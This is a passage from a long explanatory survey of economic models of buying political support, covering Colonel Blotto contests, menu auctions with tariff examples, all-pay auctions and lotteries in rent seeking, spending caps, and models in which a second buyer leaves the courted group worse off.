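Therefore no pair of fixed offers is stable, and each buyer has to randomise its offers so that its rival can't predict which members will be cheap. This instability depends on the higher offer winning a member for certain. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) notes that the lottery version, in which a higher offer only improves the chance of winning, has stable fixed strategies.

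With equal budgets of 12 and three members, each buyer's offer to any one member is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. An offer of 2 then wins a member a quarter of the time, and an offer of 4 wins half the time. Each extra unit offered to a member, up to 8, adds the same chance of winning that member, so the rival can't gain by shifting money from one member to another. Each buyer has to draw its three offers jointly so that they always add up to exactly 12, because independent draws would sometimes exceed the budget.

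Theorists often avoid this difficulty by requiring each buyer to keep within its budget only on average, a version called General Lotto. Suppose Y has 9 and X still has 12. In the equilibrium that Bichler and Ghosh describe, Y offers a given member nothing a quarter of the time and otherwise draws an offer between 0 and 8, as X does. Y wins three-eighths of the members on average. This strategy maximises the number of votes won, so a buyer that needs only a majority might do better with a different strategy.

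Two buyers with budgets of 12 and 9 get different results under each order of bidding. If each bids once, in turn, the last to move wins, because a first mover needs 1.5 times its rival's budget and neither buyer has that much. If they can keep answering each other's offers, the buyer with 12 wins and pays almost nothing. If they bid simultaneously, either can win, because the richer buyer cannot protect every pair of members against an offer of 9.

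Members also do much better in a Blotto contest, because unspent money has no value to the buyers and both offer their whole budgets. In the contest between two budgets of 12, members collect up to 24 with up-front payments, depending on whether they also keep the losing offers, and the winner's 12 with outcome promises. Buyers who can keep unspent money have a reason to bid less, as they do in Fehrler and Schneider's calculations, so the standard Blotto game probably overstates what most courted groups would earn.

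Dekel and colleagues studied alternating offers instead, partly because these games are hard to solve. Bichler and Ghosh have now found an efficient way to compute approximate equilibria for any two budgets, provided that each battlefield is worth the same to both players. They also show that rounding offers to a grid can mislead. In one game with two battlefields, a player can improve on the rounded equilibrium by a twelfth of the total prize, however fine the grid. A model that allows only whole-number bids may therefore have equilibria that would no longer be equilibria if buyers could offer fractions.

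### Favoured minorities among identical voters

*Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson 1993) uses a similar game to study campaign promises. Each candidate chooses a distribution and independently draws each voter's offer from it. Offers can't be negative and must average 1. Voters are identical and support whoever offers them the most.

Equal treatment is easy to beat in this game. If one candidate promises everyone 1, a rival can promise 1.01 to 99% of voters and nothing to the rest, and win almost every vote. With two candidates, the solution is again to spread offers evenly across a range, this time from 0 to 2. Some voters are promised nearly 2 and others almost nothing, although the voters are identical.

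*A Theory of Non Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* attributes this result to politicians' reluctance to waste money on groups that their rival already treats well. It also notes that some models reach the opposite conclusion, including one by Lindbeck and Weibull in which both politicians treat each group equally. So competition for votes doesn't always create favoured minorities, and Myerson's result depends on how voters respond to offers. In his model, even a slightly better offer wins a voter over completely, which gives candidates a strong reason to abandon some voters and outbid their rivals for others.

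More candidates make the promises more unequal. Giertz extended Myerson's model to voters' final incomes and found that inequality rises with the number of parties under both plurality voting and proportional representation, but faster under plurality.

The same incentive can lead candidates to neglect spending that would benefit everyone. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, considers a government that can either hand out an average of €1 per voter or spend the money on a public good worth more than €1 to each voter. If the public good is worth €1.80 per voter and one of two candidates promises it, the other can win by promising €1.90 in cash to 52% of voters. Both candidates are sure to promise the public good only if it is worth more than €2 per voter. With five equally serious candidates under plurality voting, it would have to be worth more than €5, because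 a candidate can hope to win with just over a fifth of the vote.

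## Models of several lobbies bidding for one government's decision

In the models so far, buyers bid for the votes of many members, and the vote has only two possible results. But lobbies often face a single decision-maker who can choose among many policies. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out the standard model of this case. Each lobby offers a payment for each decision the government could make. The lobbies make their offers at the same time, and each knows what every decision is worth to the others. The government then picks the decision that leaves it best off, counting the payments and any cost to itself, and collects what each lobby offered for that decision.

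When several lobbies bid for one government's decision, economists call it a menu auction, or common agency, because the lobbies share one agent, the government. As with outcome promises, a lobby pays only for the decision the government makes, so it can lose without spending anything.

### What each lobby pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to put a high tariff on imported steel. The tariff is worth 10 to steelmakers, while free trade is worth 8 to carmakers, who buy steel. The government has no preference of its own. The carmakers offer up to 8 for free trade, so the steelmakers win by paying 8, which just makes up for the offer the government turns down. If the carmakers make no offer, the steelmakers get their tariff for almost nothing. If the tariff would lose the government voter support that it values at 3, a lone steel lobby would have to pay 3, and the government would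 be no better off than without the deal.

Now suppose the government could also choose a low tariff.

| Decision | Value to steelmakers | Value to carmakers | Joint value | Steelmakers' offer | Carmakers' offer | Total offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Low tariff | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| High tariff | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

These offers are "truthful" in Bernheim and Whinston's sense. A lobby making truthful offers chooses a profit to keep and offers the rest of each decision's value, or nothing if the decision is worth less than that profit. Here the steelmakers keep 4 and the carmakers keep 2. The three totals are equal, and in equilibrium the government breaks the tie by choosing the low tariff, which has the largest joint value.

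Truthful offers lead to this decision because they pass each lobby's gains and losses on to the government. If the government switched from the high tariff to the low one, the carmakers would gain 5 and the steelmakers would lose 3. With truthful offers, the carmakers would offer 5 more for the low tariff than for the high one, and the steelmakers at most 3 less, so the government would gain at least 2 by switching.

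Each lobby pays the government the amount the other lobby loses from the compromise. The steelmakers pay 3 because the carmakers lose 3 when the government chooses a low tariff instead of none. The carmakers also pay 3, because the steelmakers lose 3 when they get a low tariff instead of a high one. The government receives 6. If either lobby drops out, the other gets its favourite policy for almost nothing and the government loses the 6.

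The compromise reduces the government's income from 8 to 6 because the lobbies have less at stake. It also gives the carmakers a reason to bid even if entering has a small cost, since they end up 2 better off, whereas they gain nothing in the yes-or-no contest.

A lobby doesn't benefit from caring more about its favourite policy unless that changes the decision. If the high tariff were worth 11 to the steelmakers, the government would still choose the low one and the steelmakers would still pay 3. The carmakers would have to pay 4, and the government would keep the extra 1.

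A lobby does gain influence if it can reward the government cheaply. If each dollar from the carmakers were worth three dollars to the government, the government would act as if the carmakers' gains counted triple. Free trade would then score 24, the low tariff 22 and the high tariff 10, so the carmakers would get free trade.

### The trade-policy version

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, applied the menu auction to tariffs. Some industries have lobbies, which offer contributions that depend on the government's trade policy. The government cares about total contributions and about the welfare of voters. If the lobbies make truthful offers, the tariff rate t for an industry that competes with imports satisfies

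t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby. How much the government values a dollar of voters' welfare compared with a dollar of contributions is a. The industry's domestic output divided by its imports is z, and e is the elasticity of import demand, which measures how sharply imports fall as their price rises. An industry with a large output gains more from a higher price, and a tariff does more economic damage when imports respond strongly to price.

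For example, suppose a fifth of the population belongs to lobbies, the government weighs welfare and contributions equally, and z/e is 0.5. An industry with a lobby gets a tariff of 50%. An industry without one gets an import subsidy of about 8%, because members of other lobbies want its product cheap and nobody bids on its behalf. If the government gave welfare seven times the weight of contributions, the 50% tariff would fall to about 6%. Goldberg and Maggi (1997) found in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* that US protection in 1983 fitted the model's basic predictions.

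If every industry had a lobby and everyone belonged to one, the formula would give a tariff of zero. The lobbies would cancel each other out, but each would still have to pay, because if it stopped, the others could push policy against it. If lobby members were only a tiny share of the population, they would hardly care about the prices of other industries' products, so no lobby would bid against another's tariff. Each would then pay only enough to compensate the government for the harm to voters. In this model, competition between lobbies therefore lowers tariffs and increases what the government keeps.

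In the formula, the government counts the interests of people without a lobby only through a, so the decision with the largest joint value for the bidders and the government can still be bad for everyone else.

### Opposed and aligned lobbies

Laussel and Le Breton (2001), in *Conflict and cooperation*, studied how competition between lobbies affects what the government earns. When two lobbies make truthful offers, the government's earnings depend on two amounts. The first is the most that the government and one lobby could gain together if the other lobby were absent, added up over the two lobbies. The second is the most that all three could gain together. If the first is larger, the government keeps the difference. Otherwise it keeps nothing beyond its costs.

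In the tariff example, the result is 10 + 8 − 12, or 6. The government does best when the lobbies are completely opposed. If two lobbies each want as much as possible of a subsidy worth 100, the result is 100 + 100 − 100, so the government extracts the subsidy's entire value.

When lobbies want the same decision, the government earns no surplus. *Games Played through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example in which two lobbies each gain 2 from a project that costs the government 3. The government and either lobby alone would gain 0, because neither lobby would pay for the project by itself, and all three together gain 1, so the comparison gives 0 + 0 − 1. If the project goes ahead, the lobbies together pay exactly 3. *Selecting Equilibria in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2008) proves a similar result for two lobbies that both want more of a public good. The government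 produces the efficient amount but earns no surplus, and only the split between the lobbies is undetermined. A second lobby with the same aim therefore doesn't raise the price, and it may pay part of it.

When several lobbies form opposing sides, the two effects combine. In a three-lobby example from Bernheim and Whinston, a compromise is worth 10 to each lobby. Lobbies A and B prefer a policy worth 16 to A, 13 to B and nothing to C, while C prefers one worth 13 to C and nothing to the others. The government chooses the compromise, which has the highest joint value, 30. C pays 9, the amount A and B together lose by not getting their favourite, and A and B together pay 3, the amount C loses by not getting its own. The government collects 12, but the model doesn't determine how A and B divide their 3.

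Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, object that this model assumes too little friction in politics, so it can't explain why some groups stay out or why groups with the same aim often leave the paying to others. In their version, lobbies pay according to whether a reform passes, but they can't see how hard the politician works for it, and the politician never has to compensate a lobby for an unwelcome result. Under these conditions, lobbies with the same aim contribute too little, and the weaker of two opposed lobbies may not bid at all. This is a serious objection to relying on rivalry, because the price the stronger lobby pays depends on the weaker one's offer.

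### When several bodies must agree

Prat and Rustichini extended the menu auction to several decision-makers. Suppose the high tariff now needs the approval of both a trade ministry and a legislature. Neither body has a preference of its own, and a low tariff is not available. The high tariff is still worth 10 to the steelmakers, and stopping it is worth 8 to the carmakers.

The carmakers need to win over only one body, so the steelmakers would have to offer each body 8 to be safe, and the total of 16 is more than the tariff is worth to them. As in the earlier contests with simultaneous offers, both lobbies have to randomise their offers.

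Prat and Rustichini describe an equilibrium for this kind of contest. With the values used here, the carmakers pick one body at random, the steelmakers offer the same amount to both, and no offer exceeds 5. The tariff passes only about 34% of the time, although it has the larger joint value. Splitting the decision therefore makes the tariff less likely and reduces the total income from lobbying, from the 8 that a single government would receive to an average of about 5.7.

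The steelmakers can be sure of winning only if the tariff is worth at least twice as much to them as stopping it is to the carmakers. This matches the hurdle factor for two members under unanimity. Prat and Rustichini generalise the condition into a test they call "balancedness". Here, the test compares the steelmakers' 10 with the sum of the carmakers' gains from winning over the ministry and from winning over the legislature, which are 8 each. The problem remains even if each payment can depend on what both bodies decide, because the steelmakers would still have to protect each body against an offer of 8.

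The problem is less severe when compromises are possible. Prat and Rustichini prove that an efficient equilibrium exists if the decision-makers can choose any point between two extremes and everyone values any such compromise at least as much as the corresponding average of the extremes. These conditions might hold for the size of a budget, but they wouldn't for a project that is useless unless every decision-maker approves it.

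### When lobbies don't know what the government wants

Competition between lobbies can make private information hurt the person who has it, although such information usually helps. In *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2024), a legislator divides a fixed budget between two opposed groups and privately knows which one he favours. A group would like to pay a hostile legislator for a small concession, but it can't tell who is hostile, so a friendly legislator could collect the same payment for something he would have done anyway. The group therefore pays hostile legislators less for concessions.

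Since both groups hold back in this way, they compete less for the same legislator. He earns less than he would if they knew his preferences, and the budget favours one group or the other more heavily. Martimort and Stole also find an equilibrium in which neither lobby pays for moderate policies, and legislators choose well-paid positions on either side instead.

Having more lobbies doesn't necessarily solve this. In a revision of the same paper, Martimort and Stole (2025) show that when each lobby tries to avoid overpaying the decision-maker, it ignores how its lower offers affect the other lobbies. In an extreme case, a very large number of lobbies can have no combined influence.

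### Missing offers, broken promises and limited budgets

The efficient result depends on lobbies making serious offers for compromises. The tariff example has another equilibrium, in which the steelmakers offer 8 for the high tariff, the carmakers offer 8 for free trade, and neither offers anything for the low tariff. The government takes the steelmakers' 8 and chooses the high tariff. Neither lobby can profitably buy the low tariff alone, because the government would want at least 8 for it, and it is worth only 7 to the steelmakers and 5 to the carmakers. The steelmakers keep 2 and the carmakers keep nothing, instead of the 4 and 2 they would keep in the efficient equilibrium.

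Bernheim and Whinston defend truthful offers on two grounds. First, a lobby always has a truthful offer among its best replies to the others' offers, so it loses nothing by being truthful. Second, if lobbies can talk to each other, even without binding agreements, they can move away from equilibria like this one. Such talk seems plausible among lobbies that meet regularly, but less so among secret bribers. Martimort and Stole also note that experiments by Kirchsteiger and Prat suggest bidders may prefer simpler offers.

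*Sequential Common Agency*, by Prat and Rustichini, finds that every equilibrium is efficient when lobbies make their offers in turn. But in the equilibria Prat and Rustichini consider most natural, the lobbies do better and the decision-maker does worse than with simultaneous truthful offers.

A menu auction also needs binding offers. The government chooses first and collects afterwards, so it must believe that the lobbies will pay. The losing lobby's credibility affects how much the winner must pay. In the yes-or-no contest, if the government thinks there is only an even chance that the carmakers would pay the 8 they promise, it values their offer at 4. A steel lobby with a reliable reputation could then win for about 4 instead of 8.

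The standard results also assume that every lobby can afford what it is willing to offer. *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* (Ko, 2011) gives an example with two lobbies and two decisions. Each lobby values its favourite decision at 6 and the other at 1, but can spend only 2. Both offer their whole budgets, and neither can add the tiny extra sum that would normally settle the tie. *A Note on Budget Constraints and Outside Options in Common Agency* (Ko, 2017) shows that a truthful equilibrium may not exist when budgets are limited.

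A limited budget can also cause the lobby that values the decision more to lose. If the steelmakers had only 5 to spend in the yes-or-no contest and the carmakers had 8, the carmakers would win by paying slightly more than 5.

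## Models of contests in which losing bids are spent

In a menu auction, the losing lobby keeps its money. But lobbies often have to spend money before they know whether they will win, and a lobby that loses can't recover its campaign contributions or advertising costs. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, suggest that politicians don't refund losing lobbyists because refunds would make it obvious that the favour was for sale.

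Economists study this spending as a form of rent seeking, which is using resources to win a transfer or privilege instead of to produce something. The idea comes from a 1967 paper by Gordon Tullock. At the time, economists treated monopoly profits as a transfer from customers to owners that cost society nothing overall, and they put the remaining harm from monopoly at no more than 0.07% of US output. Tullock pointed out that firms also spend money to become monopolies. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) gives the example of a firm that invests $99 to force out its competitors and then earns a monopoly profit of $100. The firm is only $1 better off, and society loses whatever else the $99 could have produced. Customers may also spend money trying to prevent the monopoly.

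Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that contestants use up competing for it. In an early model by Richard Posner, this share is 100%. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, gives the example of ten contestants who each spend $10,000 for an equal chance of winning $100,000. Tollison notes that full dissipation is a popular assumption because it makes the cost of rent seeking easy to estimate from the size of the prize. With only two buyers, though, the contestants may spend much less than the prize is worth, depending on how spending affects the chance of winning.

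### A lottery between two buyers

In the simplest version of a model that Tullock published in 1980, each dollar works like a lottery ticket. Suppose buyers X and Y want the same government licence, which is worth v1 to X and v2 to Y. They spend x1 and x2 at the same time, and X's chance of winning is its share of the total, x1/(x1 + x2). X's expected profit is therefore

v1 × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1

X should keep spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. Since a small increase in X's spending raises its chance of winning at a rate of x2/(x1 + x2)², the best choices for X and Y satisfy

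v1x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1 and v2x1/(x1 + x2)² = 1

These conditions imply that x1/x2 = v1/v2, so the buyers spend in proportion to their values. Y's share of total spending is v2/(v1 + v2), and substituting this into the first condition gives a total of v1v2/(v1 + v2).

If the licence is worth 100 to each buyer, each spends 25 and the total is 50. If it is worth 1,000 to X and 100 to Y, X spends about 83 and Y about 8, for a total of about 91. X wins ten times out of eleven. The total stays below 100, the licence's value to Y, however much it is worth to X.

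Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) explain in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a buyer can also act as if it valued the prize more because spending is easier for it. If the licence is worth 100 to both buyers, but giving up a dollar hurts X only as much as giving up ten cents hurts Y, X bids as if the licence were worth 1,000. The higher value can therefore represent a buyer with more to gain or one that is much richer.

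Adding equally matched buyers brings the lottery closer to Posner's result. Ten buyers competing for $100,000 would spend $9,000 each, which together is 90% of the prize. Chowdhury and colleagues report that people in laboratory contests tend to spend more than such models predict.

### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and every bidder pays its bid. If the licence is worth 100 to both X and Y, they have to randomise their bids, as buyers do in a Colonel Blotto game. In equilibrium, each buyer's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A bid of 40 then wins 40% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its cost. Each buyer spends 50 on average, and together they spend the licence's full value.

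Now suppose the licence is worth 1,000 to X. Y still won't bid more than 100, so X could guarantee a win by bidding slightly more than 100 and keep about 900. In equilibrium, X still spreads its bids evenly between 0 and 100, but Y bids nothing 90% of the time and spreads its bids evenly over the same range the rest of the time. X spends 50 on average and Y spends 5, for a total of 55. X wins 95% of the time.

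Y bids no more than 10% of the time because X would otherwise do best to bid 100 every time, and Y would then lose money on every bid. In general, when v1 is at least as large as v2, expected total spending is (v2/2)(1 + v2/v1).

| Value to X | Value to Y | Lottery: X spends | Lottery: Y spends | Lottery total | All-pay: X spends | All-pay: Y spends | All-pay total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
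| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 241 | 100 | 50 | 21 | 71 | 50 | 21 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 8 | 91 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

As X's value rises, Y spends less in both models. In the all-pay auction it usually stays out, while in the lottery it still bids, because even a small bid has a reasonable chance of winning for its price. When X spends 83 in the lottery, Y's first dollar buys about a 1.2% chance at a prize worth 100, which is worth more than a dollar. In the all-pay auction, a one-dollar bid wins only 1% of the time, so Y gains nothing on average by making it.

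In the lottery, more spending always improves X's chances, so X spends more when it has more to gain. In the all-pay auction, bidding above 100 adds nothing to X's chances, and its average bid stays at 50 however much it values the licence. Mealem and Nitzan (2014), in *Contest effort*, report that the lottery produces more spending than the auction once one buyer's value is more than about 2.4 times the other's.

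In Dekel and colleagues' up-front contests, the weaker buyer stays out because the stronger one can answer any offer it makes. In the all-pay auction, the buyers bid at the same time, so the stronger one has to allow for a possible bid from the weaker one.

In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) argue that because some groups value political favours more than others, few actively compete for them, and those that do spend little compared with what the favours are worth. This is plausible, though spending is also low when there is no rival.

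### Barring the richest buyer

If a third buyer values the licence at 95, it bids nothing in the all-pay auction, and the politician still expects 55. If she bars X, the other two are closely matched and she can expect (95/2)(1 + 95/100), or about 93. Baye and colleagues concluded in 1993 that a politician who wants to raise the most money may therefore exclude the buyers who value the prize most.

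This would give a courted group a financial reason to turn away a very rich buyer. But the politician gains only about 38 by excluding X, while X loses an expected profit of 900. X would pay more than 38 to be let back in, so the exclusion will probably last only if the politician can't accept such a payment.

The result also depends on how the politician chooses the winner. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that it doesn't hold for the lottery. With these three values, the buyers spend about 93 in total when all can enter, but only about 49 when X can't.

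Even in an all-pay auction, the politician may do better by putting X at a disadvantage. Gale and Stegeman (1994) propose in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* that X should win only if it beats every other bid by a margin the politician announces in advance. If X and Y are the only bidders and the margin is just under 900, X adds that amount to each of its bids. Each buyer's chance of winning stays the same, but the politician's expected income rises from 55 to almost 955. Under this rule, she should never exclude the buyer who values winning most.

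A politician could also count each dollar from X as ten cents, which would make the two buyers evenly matched. Mealem and Nitzan's formula then gives expected spending of 550.

Both methods require the politician to know roughly how much each buyer values the licence, and to set rules that openly favour the weaker buyer. Gale and Stegeman argue that their rule would make the sale less obvious, since the highest bidder would sometimes lose. They may be right about the result, but demanding a lead of almost 900 from one bidder looks very much like asking for a bribe.

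### Caps on spending

In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale show that limiting each buyer's spending can increase total spending in an all-pay auction. Suppose the licence is worth 1,000 to X and 100 to Y, and neither may spend more than 40. X can no longer be certain of outbidding Y. If both bid 40, each has an even chance of winning, so Y's bid of 40 has an expected return of 50. Both therefore bid the maximum, and total spending rises from 55 without the limit to 80 with it.

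Any cap between 27.5 and 50 raises the total in this example. A lower cap reduces it, while a cap between 50 and 100 leaves average spending unchanged. If X and Y value the licence equally, no cap can increase the total, because they are already evenly matched.

A cap can also bring in buyers who would otherwise stay out. If a third buyer values the licence at 95, a cap of 30 leads all three to bid 30, for a total of 90. Che and Gale add that limited funds can have the same effect as a legal cap. Two buyers who each have only 40 to spend would bid equally, even though one has ten times as much to gain.

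The cap of 40 reduces X's chance of winning from 95% to 50%, so the licence goes more often to the buyer who values it less. Che and Gale count this as a loss if private values match the benefits to society. But they note that a large group such as consumers may bid too little because its members leave the paying to others. A cap that improves the group's chances could then do good.

The evidence for the effect on total spending is weak. Che and Gale note that spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992 despite limits on contributions, but they acknowledge that other things changed too. Contributors also had ways around the limits, such as giving to political parties.

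Other models suggest the effect is not very general. Fang finds that it doesn't occur in a two-buyer lottery. With a cap of 40, X would spend 40 and Y would raise its spending from about 8 to 23, but the total would fall from 91 to 63. Pastine and Pastine (2009) study an all-pay auction in which the politician has a policy preference. Introducing a cap can increase contributions if she mildly favours the policy of the lobbyist with less at stake, but tightening a cap that already limits spending always reduces them. A tighter cap also makes her more likely to choose the policy she would have chosen without lobbying.

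*The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* considers a government that must set a cap on lobbying before it knows how much the lobbies value the prize. The paper finds that a lower cap may increase spending in a particular contest but always reduces it on average. A lawmaker setting one limit for many future contests should therefore expect it to reduce spending overall.

### How much the courted group receives

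The totals above include everything the buyers spend, but the courted group may receive only part of it. As Tollison explains, a bribe is a transfer, so it doesn't use up resources the way hiring a lobbyist does. Many payments are a mix of the two. If a lobbyist takes a regulator out to dinner, the cost to society is the price of the dinner minus its value to the regulator.

Che and Gale note that lobbies also spend money on opinion surveys, advertisements and letter-writing campaigns. If four-fifths of the spending in the lottery between X and Y goes on these activities, the politician receives only about 18 of the 91. The buyers have no reason to spend less if total spending still decides who wins. Some of the money spent on these activities may pay for useful information.

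Baye and colleagues' 1996 paper applies this distinction to a firm seeking a monopoly. Suppose the monopoly would earn the firm 100 but cost consumers 200, and a consumer group lobbies against it. In an all-pay auction, the two sides together spend 75 on average, and the firm wins a quarter of the time. The monopoly would cause a net loss of 100, so the expected loss from the decision is 25. If all the lobbying money goes to the regulator as bribes, she receives 75 and society loses only 25. If the money pays for lobbying that is useless to everyone, she receives nothing and society loses the 75 as well, for a total of 100.

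A second firm seeking the same monopoly doesn't necessarily increase the regulator's income. If both firms bid in the same way, average total spending, which is the most the regulator could collect, falls from 75 to about 72. Each firm now has to beat the other as well as the consumers, so the consumers can spend less and still leave neither firm with an expected profit.

Tollison cites an argument by Dougan and Snyder that interest groups have good reason to turn wasteful spending into transfers. A buyer would rather give a politician $10 than spend $50 on a campaign that is worth $10 to the politician. This would reduce waste where direct payments are possible. But laws against bribery, while making corruption harder, push buyers towards indirect and often more expensive ways of winning support, which may increase the share of spending that the courted group never receives.

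Even bribes can lead to waste if people compete for the job of receiving them. Mealem and Nitzan attribute this point to Hillman and Katz (1987), in *Hierarchical Structure and The Social Costs of Bribes and Transfers*. Suppose an office brings in 55 in bribes, and two equally matched candidates compete for it in an all-pay auction. Together they spend 55 on average, so neither can expect to profit from the bribes. An official who already held the office when the bribes began would still gain, unless she had to spend the money defending her position.

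## Models in which a second buyer leaves the courted group worse off

In most of the models discussed so far, a second buyer raises the price of support or leaves it roughly unchanged. *Competing for Loyalty* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2017) shows that a second buyer can make members worse off if both buyers back policies the members would like.

In their model, the first buyer to sign up a majority of the group puts its policy in place. In each round, one buyer meets one uncommitted member at random and makes an offer. A member who accepts is committed for good, and one who refuses may get another offer later. Everyone can see who has committed. Members look ahead when they decide, unlike the voters in Dekel and colleagues' models, who simply take the better offer.

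### Three legislators and a policy they like

Suppose the government needs two of three legislators to commit to a plan to cut the deficit. Each legislator would privately gain 100 if the plan passed, but voters dislike it. A legislator who has committed to any plan loses 100 in public support when one passes, so the government has to pay for commitments. Each round of delay reduces all payoffs by a tenth.

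Once one legislator has signed, the next can refuse and hope that the government turns to the third. The government is equally likely to approach either of them in the next round. If the third legislator signs, the one who refused gets the full 100 without having backed the plan. Allowing for the delay, waiting is worth about 74 to him, so the government has to pay him that much. The first legislator can also hold out, but the plan is further from passing then, so he gets only 63.

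Now suppose a lobby has a plan of its own that the legislators like just as much, and each buyer is equally likely to get the next meeting. If the first two legislators commit to different plans, the third decides which one passes. Nobody else is left to commit in his place, so if he refuses, no plan passes and he only gets another offer from one of the same two buyers. Either buyer can therefore get his support for almost nothing. The others know they could end up in his position, so they accept less too.

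The table compares this with a plan that would cost each legislator 100, whether or not he had backed it.

| | Good plan: one buyer | Good plans: two buyers | Harmful plan: one buyer | Harmful plans: two buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the first legislator | 63 | 32 | 18 | 45 |
| Payment to the second | 74 | 37 | 16 | 44 or 53 |
| Payment to the third, if the first two split | – | 0 | – | 90 |
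| Each legislator's expected gain or loss at the start | +70 | +35 | −70 | −35 |

With good plans, a second buyer halves the legislators' expected gain. When the government is the only buyer, one legislator always gets the benefit without having to back the plan, but when it has a rival, this happens only if the same buyer signs the first two legislators, which occurs half the time. The legislators lose the most when the two buyers are equally likely to get each meeting. If one buyer got nine meetings in ten, the same buyer would sign the first two legislators 82% of the time, and the legislators would keep 82% of what they could expect with only one buyer.

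The legislators can even prefer having only the worse plan on offer to having a choice between the two. If the government's plan is worth 100 to each of them and the lobby's is worth 60, each can expect 70 with only the government, 42 with only the lobby and 28 with both.

### How far the result extends

Iaryczower and Oliveros prove that members of a group of any odd size do better when only the better of two good policies is on offer than when both are. If the two policies are almost equally good, members would also prefer having only the worse one on offer to having both. In a large enough group, they would prefer this however different the policies are, provided that both buyers keep making offers that members accept. Having more than two buyers does not remove this loss.

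The loss is often smaller than in the three-member case. With five members and the same cost of delay, members facing two equal buyers get about 56% of what they would get from one. With 101 members and almost no cost of delay, the formula implies a loss of about 8%, which is the chance that the buyers are tied when one member remains. When delay costs almost nothing and the policies are equally good, the buyers gain whatever the members lose.

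How members fare also depends on the voting rule. If a good policy needs unanimous support, nobody can hold out while others settle, so even a lone buyer leaves the members with nothing. In Dal Bó's model, by contrast, unanimity protects members from a lone buyer with a harmful proposal.

The weakest part of the model is probably its treatment of the last legislator. Someone with the deciding vote and two eager buyers would normally contact both, but in the model he meets one at a time and can only accept or refuse. Iaryczower and Oliveros also consider buyers who sometimes bid for the same member at once. This helps the members and can reverse the result that a second buyer leaves them worse off. But most of the extra money goes to members who commit late, so the result still holds in a wide range of cases.

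Iaryczower and Oliveros also find that hiding past deals doesn't change the ranking in a three-member group. In an earlier version of the paper (2015), they consider what would happen if members could make demands of their own. A member whose support would complete a majority could demand everything that winning was worth to the buyer. A buyer who expected this would have no reason to pay the earlier members, and negotiations might stall. They leave open whether competition would then be better for the group.

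### When both policies are harmful

A lone buyer can pass the harmful plan in the table by paying two legislators a total of 34, although the plan costs the three legislators 300 altogether. As in Chen and Zápal's model, a legislator who refuses payment only delays the plan. If delay cost even less, the payments would fall towards zero.

With two harmful plans, the legislator who decides between them can stop both by refusing. He therefore gets 90, which fully compensates him because the harm comes a round later. The earlier legislators also get more, because each has a better chance of a good offer later if he refuses now.

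Iaryczower and Oliveros prove that when two buyers promote harmful policies, members are no worse off than they would be facing only the buyer with the more harmful policy. If the two policies are about equally harmful, members do better with competition than with either buyer alone. But if one policy harms each member by 100 and the other by only 20, the three-member formula gives an expected loss of 21 with both buyers and 14 with only the buyer promoting the milder policy.

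Whether competition helps therefore depends on how a buyer's victory affects members who never committed to anyone. Buyers pay members whether that effect is good or bad, so the payments alone don't show which it is. For example, Sony and Toshiba competed in the 2000s for film studios' exclusive support for their disc formats, Blu-ray and HD DVD. Iaryczower and Oliveros quote a press report that Sony paid Fox $120 million to stay with Blu-ray and Warner between $400 million and $500 million to switch to it. They treat a victory for either format as harmful to its customers, because the winner could raise its prices, so competition should have helped the studios. But they add that the market seems to have grown markedly once one format had won. If the growth outweighed the higher prices, the model would imply that competition hurt the studios.

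### One good policy and one harmful one

A courted group may face one buyer whose policy would help it and another whose policy would hurt it. The theorems in the 2017 paper don't cover this case. The nearest one shows that members would be better off without a buyer who blocks a good reform to keep the status quo. A footnote in the 2015 version addresses the mixed case, stating that members would most like to face the good buyer alone, then both buyers, and then the harmful buyer alone. Iaryczower and Oliveros say that this ranking follows by the same logic as their other results, but they don't give a separate proof.

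The three-member formula gives the same ranking, though applying it here is an extrapolation. If one plan leaves each legislator 100 better off, the other leaves each of them 100 worse off, and the buyers get equal numbers of meetings, the legislators can expect +70 with only the good buyer, 0 with both and −70 with only the harmful one. Even if the good buyer gets only three meetings in ten, its presence reduces their expected loss from 70 to 28.

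This suggests that a group already facing a harmful buyer benefits from a well-meaning rival, although it would be better off if the harmful buyer had never appeared. The good policy may still be unlikely to win, because as long as every offer succeeds, each buyer's chance of winning depends on how often it reaches members, not on the quality of its policy. The calculation also assumes that the good buyer keeps making offers, but it may stop at some point if it cares less about winning.

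### Buyers who agree not to compete

Two buyers can also avoid paying the group by making a deal with each other. In the earlier tariff example, the steelmakers and carmakers each pay the government 3 for a low tariff. If both agreed to offer a token sum for the low tariff and nothing for any other policy, they would still get the low tariff and would keep almost all of the 6. Each would be tempted to cheat, since it could gain about 3 by offering slightly more for its favourite policy. The agreement is therefore more likely to last if the lobbies expect to deal with each other again.

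Even when no compromise is available, one buyer can pay the other to stay away. In the earlier yes-or-no contest, the steelmakers have to pay the government 8 to win. They could instead give the carmakers 4 not to bid. The carmakers would have lost anyway, so they gain 4, the steelmakers save almost 4, and the government gets almost nothing. The payment might also attract other groups that threaten to bid only to get paid off.

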